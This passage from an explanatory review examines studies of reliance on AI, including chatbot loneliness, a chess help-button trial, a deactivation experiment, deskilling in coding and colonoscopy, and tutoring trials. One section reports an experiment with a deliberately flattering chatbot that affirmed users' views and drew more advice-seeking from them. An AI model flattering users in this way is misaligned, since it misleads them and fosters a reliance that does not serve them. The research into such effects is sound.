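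The wording of a question can change even the apparent direction of an effect. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year about loneliness and the use of chatbots for company. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

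In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn report that people who used chatbots more for company later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection. A study with only one of these measures could have suggested a much simpler relationship. Studies of dependence could have the same problem, since people may feel dependent because they use AI a lot, or use it a lot because they have lost confidence in working alone.

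Ehrhardt uses a method that deals with part of this problem. Suppose the analyst usually rates her trust in AI at 4 out of 7, while a colleague usually rates his at 6 and delegates more work to it. He may delegate more because he trusts AI more, or because he is more comfortable with technology. The method compares each person's rating with that person's own average. If the analyst's trust rises to 5 in March and she is more willing to delegate in May, lasting differences between her and her colleague can't explain the change.

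Her circumstances might, though. Perhaps she got a new manager in March who praised AI at every meeting, which raised her trust straight away and her willingness to delegate a little later. Subtracting her average would not remove this effect, because the manager was not there all along. A better AI model or a heavier workload could mislead researchers in the same way.

Ehrhardt's study was designed to test whether people who intended to delegate tasks to AI later did so, though the abstract doesn't report results. To calculate a gap between intention and behaviour, researchers need to measure both in the same unit. If a person rates her intention to delegate at 5 out of 7 and later reports that AI did eight tasks, researchers can't tell whether she exceeded her plans or fell short of them.

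A study that recorded intentions and use on the same day, as Zheng and Choe did with smartphones, would come closer to measuring the gap. Researchers could ask the analyst each morning how many requests she expected to send and how many she wanted to send, record how many she sent, and ask her each evening to estimate that number. After a month, they would have about 20 working days of data on her forecast, preference and awareness gaps.

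Researchers could then check whether a user's forecast gap widened, as the model of temptation and habit predicts for someone who ignores habit, or narrowed as she learned what to expect. They could also check whether the gap was largest on days with unexpected work.

Such a study would still not show whether using AI makes people more dependent on it. A difficult day at work might cause the analyst both to send more requests and to feel less able to cope alone. To separate the effect of AI use from that of difficult work, researchers would have to change how much people use AI without changing their work, for example by choosing at random who goes without it for a few weeks.

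## Experiments lasting several weeks

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford and two other universities began an experiment that took AI assistants away from randomly chosen users for two weeks. Other experiments have let people keep using AI and varied how easily they could get help or how the model behaved. In the longest of these, which lasted 12 weeks, chess players asked for more and more help that they believed was bad for them.

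### Chess players with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported the chess experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes the participants as 216 members of chess clubs who had trained for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or younger. They practised at home on an app, alongside lessons with their usual coaches. The researchers paid them $10 for taking part and bonuses of up to $150.

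The players faced a chess engine set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, describes two kinds of help. When a position contained an important opportunity, the app alerted the player that there was a best move but did not show it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed the choice or revealed the better move and explained it. Everyone received these alerts, and a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand. The experiment therefore compares two amounts of AI help, and nobody in it trained without AI.

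Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with the button used it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by week 12. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* puts the final rate at one request every three to four moves, which implies games of 33 to 44 moves. If games were equally long in the first week, players then asked for help once every seven to nine moves.

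The players did not think using the button was good for them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said in a follow-up interview. Many said in a survey that clicking the button made training feel less rewarding.

They were right about the harm. When the researchers tested everyone without AI, players who had received only alerts had improved by 64%, and players with the button by 30%. If both groups started at the same level, those with the button finished about a fifth below the others (1.30 ÷ 1.64 = 0.79). The groups still differed in another test some weeks later, so the gap was not just a brief reaction to losing the button.

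This is partly because players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have reduced their improvement from 64% to about 49%. The remaining 19 points would have to come from learning less in each game. Poulidis traces the loss to requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This result is less certain than the main one, because players chose when to ask for help, and those who asked about solvable positions may have differed from the rest.

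#### Acting against their own judgment

The chess experiment comes closest to showing people using more AI than they think they should. The players wanted to improve and believed that the button hindered them, yet they used it more each month. Because the researchers assigned the button at random, they could also show that this belief was correct. By contrast, Yu and colleagues didn't ask whether people minded using the chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether those who wanted to rely on AI less actually did.

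Several other explanations for the increased use fit poorly. People who use a tool more because they have learned that it helps them don't usually say it harms their goal, and the help didn't improve during the study. Hamsa Bastani says this stability was one reason for choosing chess, since models such as ChatGPT keep changing while researchers study them.

The researchers also asked which kind of training players would choose in future. Among those who had the button, 40% chose training with no tips, the most common answer. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid being tempted. If so, these players expected to give in and wanted a *commitment device*, a limit that people impose on their later selves. But the question was hypothetical and the choice had no consequences. Training with no tips would also have removed the alerts, which some players may simply have found annoying.

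Two features of the app could have increased requests for help without any loss of self-control. A leaderboard ranked players partly on performance, so players could have requested help to raise their rank as well as to learn. If the engine's level depended on recent results, players who won with help would also have faced a stronger engine and needed more help to beat it.

It also matters that the interviews and the survey about the button came after the training. A player who clicked happily in week 3 and saw the harm only in week 13 changed her mind rather than acting against her judgment at the time. There is no figure for the gap itself, because that would require a record of how often players meant to use the button.

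#### Which players overused the button

Beginners and advanced players both asked for too much help. Having the button reduced learning less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even those who had spent the most hours learned less than similar players without it. Poulidis treats those hours as a measure of motivation, while Knowledge at Wharton describes motivated players as those who enjoyed chess for its own sake. However, a child with ambitious parents may practise for many hours without enjoying it.

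#### How far the result applies outside chess

The only value of a training game is the skill and, perhaps, enjoyment that players get from it, but the analyst's grant application is worth money to her charity however she writes it. If she asks an assistant for help 11 times while drafting it, she may learn less about writing applications and still think asking was worthwhile.

The button was also unusually tempting because it gave a correct answer in one click and improved the user's chance of winning. Glessmer suggests that people might learn more from AI that offers them things to consider, because they would still have to do some of the work. Asking a chatbot whether to change careers is closer to this kind of use, though users can still accept its advice without thinking about it.

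Poulidis argues that if even keen chess players rely on AI too much, the risk is probably greater among less motivated people. This is plausible for the loss of skill, but less so for the gap between what people want and what they do, because people who don't care about learning aren't acting against a wish to learn when they rely on the tool.

School pupils show a similar mismatch, possibly for a different reason. The ninth-graders studied by Abdelghani and colleagues often didn't ask for the kinds of help they had said they wanted, and they did worse on a test after the session than before it. The researchers suggest that pupils may know which uses of AI are good for them but lack the skill to ask for that kind of help. The chess players didn't need this skill, because all they had to do was not press the button.

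Help that people choose can also improve their play. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Those who sought AI feedback on their failures played better afterwards, while feedback on successes made later performance worse. Players were far more likely to seek feedback after a success. Unlike this feedback, the button revealed the move before the player had tried to find one.

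The players with the button would not necessarily have been better off without the app. Both groups improved more than club members who didn't take part in the study. Members chose whether to join, so those who did may have been keener, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat the result as evidence against AI training in general.

### Flattering, challenging and balanced models

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied the chatbot's manner, whereas the chess experiment varied how easily people could get help. The study divided 1,364 US adults into four groups and asked three of the groups to discuss personal matters with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. One group had a flattering (or *sycophantic*) chatbot that affirmed their views, another had a challenging one that argued with them, and the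 third had a balanced one that did neither. The fourth group had no chatbot.

All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. For the balanced version, the researchers added a second step to remove affirming language from the replies. They chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship or a habit of neglecting sleep.

By the end of the experiment, people who had talked to the flattering model were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who had talked to the balanced model. The flattering model's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the balanced model's users (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

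Cheng and colleagues later counted how many of the messages from the 1,015 people who had a chatbot were oracle requests, which ask AI to settle a personal question.

| Model | Oracle requests as a share of messages | Correlation with time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 5.4% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Balanced | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that oracle requests rose significantly with the flattering model but not with the balanced one. This is weak evidence that the models had different effects, because one trend can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't. The p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from 12 points, one for each session. With so few points, a standard test of whether a correlation of 0.62 differs from one of 0.40 gives a p-value of about 0.5. Requests tended to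 rise in all three groups, so some of the increase may have come from something the groups shared, such as growing used to the chatbot.

The overall difference between the groups is better supported but small. Participants sent an average of 94 messages each, so at the rates in the table, those with the flattering model made about five oracle requests each in three weeks, and those with the balanced model made about four.

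Flattery also can't be the only cause, since the challenging model had the same effect. Both models took a position on the user's situation. People with the flattering model increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others, while people with the challenging model increasingly asked it to judge whether something was right. Users may learn what a model will do and then ask for more of it.

If so, the analyst's use could drift even if her intentions stayed the same. She might describe an argument with her sister, receive a confident account of her sister's motives, and ask for another account the next time they argue. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they had meant to use the chatbot for, so participants may have been happy to make the extra requests.

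Two shorter studies by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people don't always choose what they say they value. In one, 228 people rated understanding and validation as much more important to receive from someone close to them than from AI. In the other, 500 people tried all three models without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. However, the two studies involved different people and different questions, and someone can value a friend's sympathy more and still enjoy a chatbot's.

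### Liking an AI less while wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have more). The two usually go together, but a person can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI.

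The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very friendly, by adjusting its internal activity along a single direction, called a *steering vector*. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

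After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was. At first, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was four points. Slightly more than half of that change came from higher ratings for the cold models. Ratings for the warm models fell by only about three points in a month, so people didn't stop liking them.

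Wanting was harder to measure because the researchers had fixed the number of sessions. They relied mainly on how sad people felt when conversations ended. This sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with the warmer models. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may have been a reaction to saying goodbye more than a steadily growing urge to talk to the AI.

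The researchers then sorted participants by whether each measure had gone up or down:

| | Wanted it more | Wanted it less or no more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. However, some people would fall into this group by chance. 68% of people wanted the AI more and 41% liked it less, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would have done both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

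Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person ended up wanting it more while liking it less. When people also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, there was one more such person for every 11. Warmth therefore seems to make a small share of users want a model more while liking it less, at least on these measures.

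People who had talked to warm models also became more interested in future AI companionship, by about six points compared with those who had talked to cold models. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The warm models did not measurably improve emotional or social health. If using AI makes people want more of it in this way, their preference gap can shrink even though the extra use does not benefit them.

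#### An earlier trial that allowed extra use

The researchers set the number of sessions in both of these experiments, so neither could show whether people would have come back more often by choice. An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gave people more freedom. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and let them continue for as long as they liked.

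Most participants used the chatbot little more than they had to. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks, whereas the chess players' requests more than doubled. Four weeks of access to a chatbot did not by itself make people use it more, at least when the researchers had asked them to talk to it and they had no task of their own to finish.

The kind of chatbot did affect how long people spent using it. Those with an expressive voice version averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with a text version. Speaking and listening may take longer than typing and reading, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean the voice version was harder to stop using.

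Participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness or growing attachment could have led to longer use. The trial also had no group without AI, so Fang and colleagues warn that changes across the whole sample may have come from holidays or the season. The trial used GPT-4o and the voice features available at the time, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

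### Two weeks without AI

A *deactivation experiment* pays randomly chosen users to go without a technology for a set time. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers assigned 306 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. They gave the comparison group a one-day break so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study and fewer people would drop out.

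All participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses belonging to AI services. It also checked for new messages in each person's ChatGPT account, including any sent from a phone. The researchers relied on participants' honesty about using other assistants outside the browser.

#### Loneliness, competence and autonomy

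People who stopped using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported seeing more people in person. Only 7.7% of written answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions that would normally have gone to AI. About 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

This may be a downside of AI use that people don't foresee. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe probably doesn't think about how she would otherwise have called her mother. She could be content with how much she uses AI until she takes a break and sees what it had replaced. Some of the Korean participants who kept diaries also turned to other people when they had no LLMs.

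Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations. Those who had stopped for longer also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. The competence measure reflects how capable people felt, not how skilled they were, and the autonomy measure reflects how much they felt their actions were their own.

Neither had differed significantly at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take time to develop. People may also have felt proud of having lasted two weeks, or more in control once they could choose whether to use AI again. Chance may have played a part too, especially in the result for autonomy, which was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested.

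#### Who stayed and who complied

| | Two-week break | One-day break |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the survey at the end | 263 (86%) | 237 (74%) |
| Completed it and fully complied | 214 (70%) | 217 (68%) |
| Answered the later follow-up | 233 (76%) | 209 (66%) |
| Shared ChatGPT usage data at follow-up | 172 (56%) | 154 (48%) |

In the two-week group, 81% of those who completed the final survey had fully complied, or 70% of everyone assigned to the group. The other 30% either used AI during the break or left before the researchers could confirm that they hadn't.

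More people dropped out of the one-day group, perhaps because they had less money to gain by staying. If the people who left that group were less lonely than those who stayed, for instance because they were busy with friends, the comparison would make the two-week break look better than it was. The researchers got similar results when they weighted the data to correct for dropout, but weighting can only correct for differences that the surveys recorded.

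#### Reported and recorded use after the break

At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, larger than any of the effects on well-being. The two groups' ChatGPT records did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent.

Participants had just received money to avoid AI, so they may have reported cutting down because they sensed that the researchers hoped for that answer. They may also have believed they had cut down when they hadn't, in which case they would have had no reason to keep trying.

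But the records are too imprecise to support that conclusion. For time spent, the estimated difference was −0.11 with a p-value of 0.80, which implies a margin of error of about ±0.9. The true difference could therefore have been zero or as large as the −0.43 that people reported. The margin for messages is narrower, at about ±0.4, but still wide enough to include a real reduction.

The two measures also differ in the tools and people they cover. The survey asked about AI use, while the records covered only ChatGPT, so someone who had stopped using Gemini but kept using ChatGPT could have given a truthful answer that didn't match the records. Of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey, only 326 shared records. Comparing reported with recorded use among those 326 alone would remove the difference in people.

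People in the two-week group spent less time on ChatGPT than before the experiment, by an average of 68 minutes over two weeks, or about five minutes a day. Since their records hardly differed from the other group's, use probably fell in both groups. One reason could be that the experiment ran from May to early July, when students finish their courses. Another could be that the researchers recruited people who were using ChatGPT a lot at the time, and some of them would have used it less later anyway.

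The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AI use is habit-forming in the way social media use seems to be. If it is, people would be expected to use AI less after a break. The self-reports are consistent with that drop, but the records can neither confirm nor rule it out.

#### The effect of paying $40 a week

To qualify, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 625 ended up in the experiment. If the analyst would give up her assistant for $25 a week, she could join, but a freelance programmer who would lose $500 of work without AI would refuse. The results therefore describe people who would give up AI for a fairly small payment, and going without it might do more harm to those who wouldn't.

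People who feel unable to stop using AI may also have chosen not to take part, regardless of how much they value it. Their absence would make compliance look easier than it would be among all regular users. Similarly, METR's trials probably lost some of the developers who relied on AI most.

Participants in the two-week group received $80 only if they complied. The 70% who did showed that they could stop when paid to, but someone who wants to cut down at home has no such reward. The payment also gave participants a reason to hide any use that the extension couldn't detect.

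The one-day group received only $5.71 for complying, so the groups differed in pay as well as in time without AI. Extra money might make people feel better or pay for an evening out with friends. The researchers found no effect on general mood, which suggests the money didn't simply make people happier, but they can't separate the effects of the money from those of the break.

Accepting $40 doesn't show that a person wants to use AI less. If the assistant is worth $25 a week to the analyst, she gains $15 by giving it up, even if she is happy with how much she uses it. Someone who wanted help with cutting down might accept the block for nothing, or even pay for it. By offering everyone the same generous sum, the researchers recruited enough people to study what happens without AI, but they could not tell these two kinds of participant apart.

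## Evidence that reliance weakens skills

If using AI makes people less able to work without it, or quicker to give up, they have more reason to ask for help the next time. They could end up relying on AI more than they first intended, even without temptation or habit.

Suppose the analyst has ten writing tasks a week. When she is in practice, the shortest takes her 5 minutes, the next 10, and so on up to 50. She likes to do her own writing, so she hands a task to the assistant only if it would take her more than 40 minutes. But she gets slower with less practice. If she hands over 20% of her tasks in one month, every task would take her 20% longer the next month than when she was in practice. With these hypothetical figures, her use grows like this:

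| Month | Slowdown | Longest task she does alone | Tasks handed over each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40 minutes | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 36 minutes | 4 |
| 3 | 40% | 35 minutes | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5 minutes | 5 |

Her 40-minute rule never changes, but the number of tasks she hands over rises from two a week to five and stays there. If two is still her ideal, she has a preference gap of three tasks a week. Each request makes sense at the time, and she could truthfully say that she uses the assistant more because it now saves her more work than it did in the first month.

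Using an assistant can also build skills and so reduce reliance. If the assistant's explanations made her 20% faster, her longest task would take 40 minutes, and she would stop asking for help.

The analyst in this example loses a skill she had, which researchers call *deskilling*. A trainee who has always used an assistant may never acquire the skill, which they call *never-skilling*. She might hand over five tasks from the start and never think of two as the right number. A third person might keep her skill but lose patience. If she started asking for help after 30 minutes instead of 40, she would hand over four tasks a week.

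### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

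The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. While people had the AI, they solved more problems than the control group. On the last three, they did worse:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
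|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the control group lost its weakest members. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. That removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could still get correct answers from the AI.

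In the second experiment, the researchers used the earlier test, which everyone took without AI, to decide whom to exclude. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20). A six-point difference amounts to one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

The evidence on persistence is more mixed. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which was the largest. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped about 20 of 255 questions, compared with two or three of 249 in the control group. The researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text that quickly.

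People had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The analyst would lose money for her charity if she gave up on a grant application, so she might persist longer. Losing the AI may also have annoyed people. The control group in the second and third experiments lost a sidebar too, but it had contained only solutions they had already seen or general advice on taking tests.

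Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. More likely, the control group improved by solving a dozen problems themselves, while many people in the AI group missed that practice or stopped trying as hard. Grace Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterward, so their results don't show whether the effect wears off within an hour or builds up over months of daily use.

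#### Asking for answers or hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it. Their scores on the last three problems differed considerably:

| How people used the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

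These figures suggest that the harm comes from getting answers rather than hints. However, people chose how to use the AI, and their choice may have depended on how able or motivated they already were.

The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI worked alone, like the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher. AI help can't explain the difference, so they were probably better at fractions or tried harder. Similarly, people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

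Some evidence counts against that explanation. All four groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, and only those who asked for answers did worse at the end than at the start. But that test had just three easy problems, so it measured ability roughly, and willingness to work through something harder even more roughly. Grace Liu and colleagues accept that the differences are "not necessarily causal".

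For a fair comparison, the researchers would have had to randomly choose who could get answers and who could get only hints. The chess experiment came close to this. Players who could reveal the best move at any time improved less than those who received only alerts.

### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who had not yet learned the skill it examined. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None of them knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once.

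The researchers asked participants to complete two coding tasks with Trio as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, a randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

The AI group learned less on average. They scored 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the study. That difference, 0.74 standard deviations, is much larger than the one in the fraction experiments. The AI group took about 23 minutes on the tasks and the others about 25, but this difference is not statistically significant, so using AI did not clearly save time.

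The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This weakness could increase reliance further, because an engineer who can't find the fault in her own program has to ask the assistant to find it. One of the Korean diary participants, a junior developer, described himself similarly.

As with fractions, how people used the AI seemed to matter. InfoQ reports that engineers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. Again, the engineers chose their own approach, and each group was small because the whole study had only 52 people. The instruction to work quickly may also have encouraged people to delegate more than they would when learning a library for a job.

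Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They asked undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay on it under supervision, some with ordinary generative AI tools and some without. In tests taken without AI, the students who had used it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and they kept that advantage a week later. Using AI made little difference to the quality of their essays.

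The two experiments may disagree because their tasks differed. An engineer can paste in working code without understanding it, whereas a student who asks a chatbot about a new topic has to read the explanation to get anything from it. Whatever the reason, ordinary chatbots do not always hinder learning.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Studies of colonoscopy test whether people lose a skill they have used for years. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor works. Unlike a chatbot, it does this without being asked.

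In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

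The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months. According to the review, the drop could therefore reflect a longer trend, the season or a change in the mix of patients.

The mix of patients can greatly affect detection rates. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported that Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients were from the second group instead of the first, the overall rate would fall by six percentage points, as much as it did in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detection after AI arrived when they adjusted for other factors, but they could not adjust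 for differences they had not recorded.

#### After the AI was gone

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
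|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This range is consistent with a moderate loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, though the two studies counted different kinds of polyp.

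Both results could still be right. In Poland, researchers measured doctors' unaided work during months when the doctors were still using AI with other patients. In Norway, researchers measured unaided work only after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors go back to searching for themselves. If so, the loop would be easier to escape than the analyst's example implies, because she could recover her speed by writing more.

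Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the AI's markings, since their detection rate did not rise while they had it. Some of the doctors disliked the system's sound signal.

The result for the other seven doctors is harder to interpret because they gained experience over their many months in the trial, which may have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Across all 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance alone might produce.

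Longer follow-up has not confirmed the Polish result either. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may have been improving anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study covered only six endoscopists and did not assign the training at random.

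### When AI tutoring improves learning

If AI teaches people to do more by themselves, they should need less help afterwards. The strongest evidence that AI can teach this comes from classrooms where teachers decided how pupils would use it.

#### Lessons planned by teachers

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half the mathematics classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini assistant, in half their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

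Pupils in these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

Gemini asked pupils guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Pupils mainly sought answers in 5% of conversations, whereas 61% of people in the AI group of the second fraction experiment mainly wanted answers.

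In the Sierra Leone trial, classes used AI more than planned and benefited from it. The researchers had asked for 12 hours of use, but classes averaged about 15. Some teachers went far beyond the request, and pupils pressed for more time. The researchers estimate that each extra hour raised scores by 0.016 standard deviations.

However, pupils who started out stronger in mathematics gained more. The researchers estimated that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started equally far below average gained only about 0.06. If weaker pupils learn little from AI, they may still need its help after stronger pupils no longer do.

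Other classroom trials support the idea that teachers can make AI useful. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors created for their own courses in subjects such as statistics, finance and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to start using the tools at once and others to wait a term. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on whether the researchers analysed classes or individual students.

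The instructors built practice tools, simulated business meetings and coaches that asked questions. Most of these made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The trial was too small to determine which designs worked. Among students who said what they disliked or would improve, 4% worried about relying on AI too much, while 23.5% wanted to use it more regularly.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found more modest benefits in mathematics practice. AI tutoring combined with a requirement to get several answers right in a row produced marginally significant gains on a later test. The requirement alone did not improve later results.

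#### A tutor that few students used

A trial at the University of Maryland seems to contradict these results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,379 students. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90.

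A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a 0.29 standard deviation drop in grades across all courses, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and usage was also 15% in the sections with the larger drop, those students' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. A few sessions with a chatbot are very unlikely to cause a drop that large.

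Something else probably lowered the grades. With only 15 professors in each group, a few strict markers could make a noticeable difference. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, said that the study had no "clear findings" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

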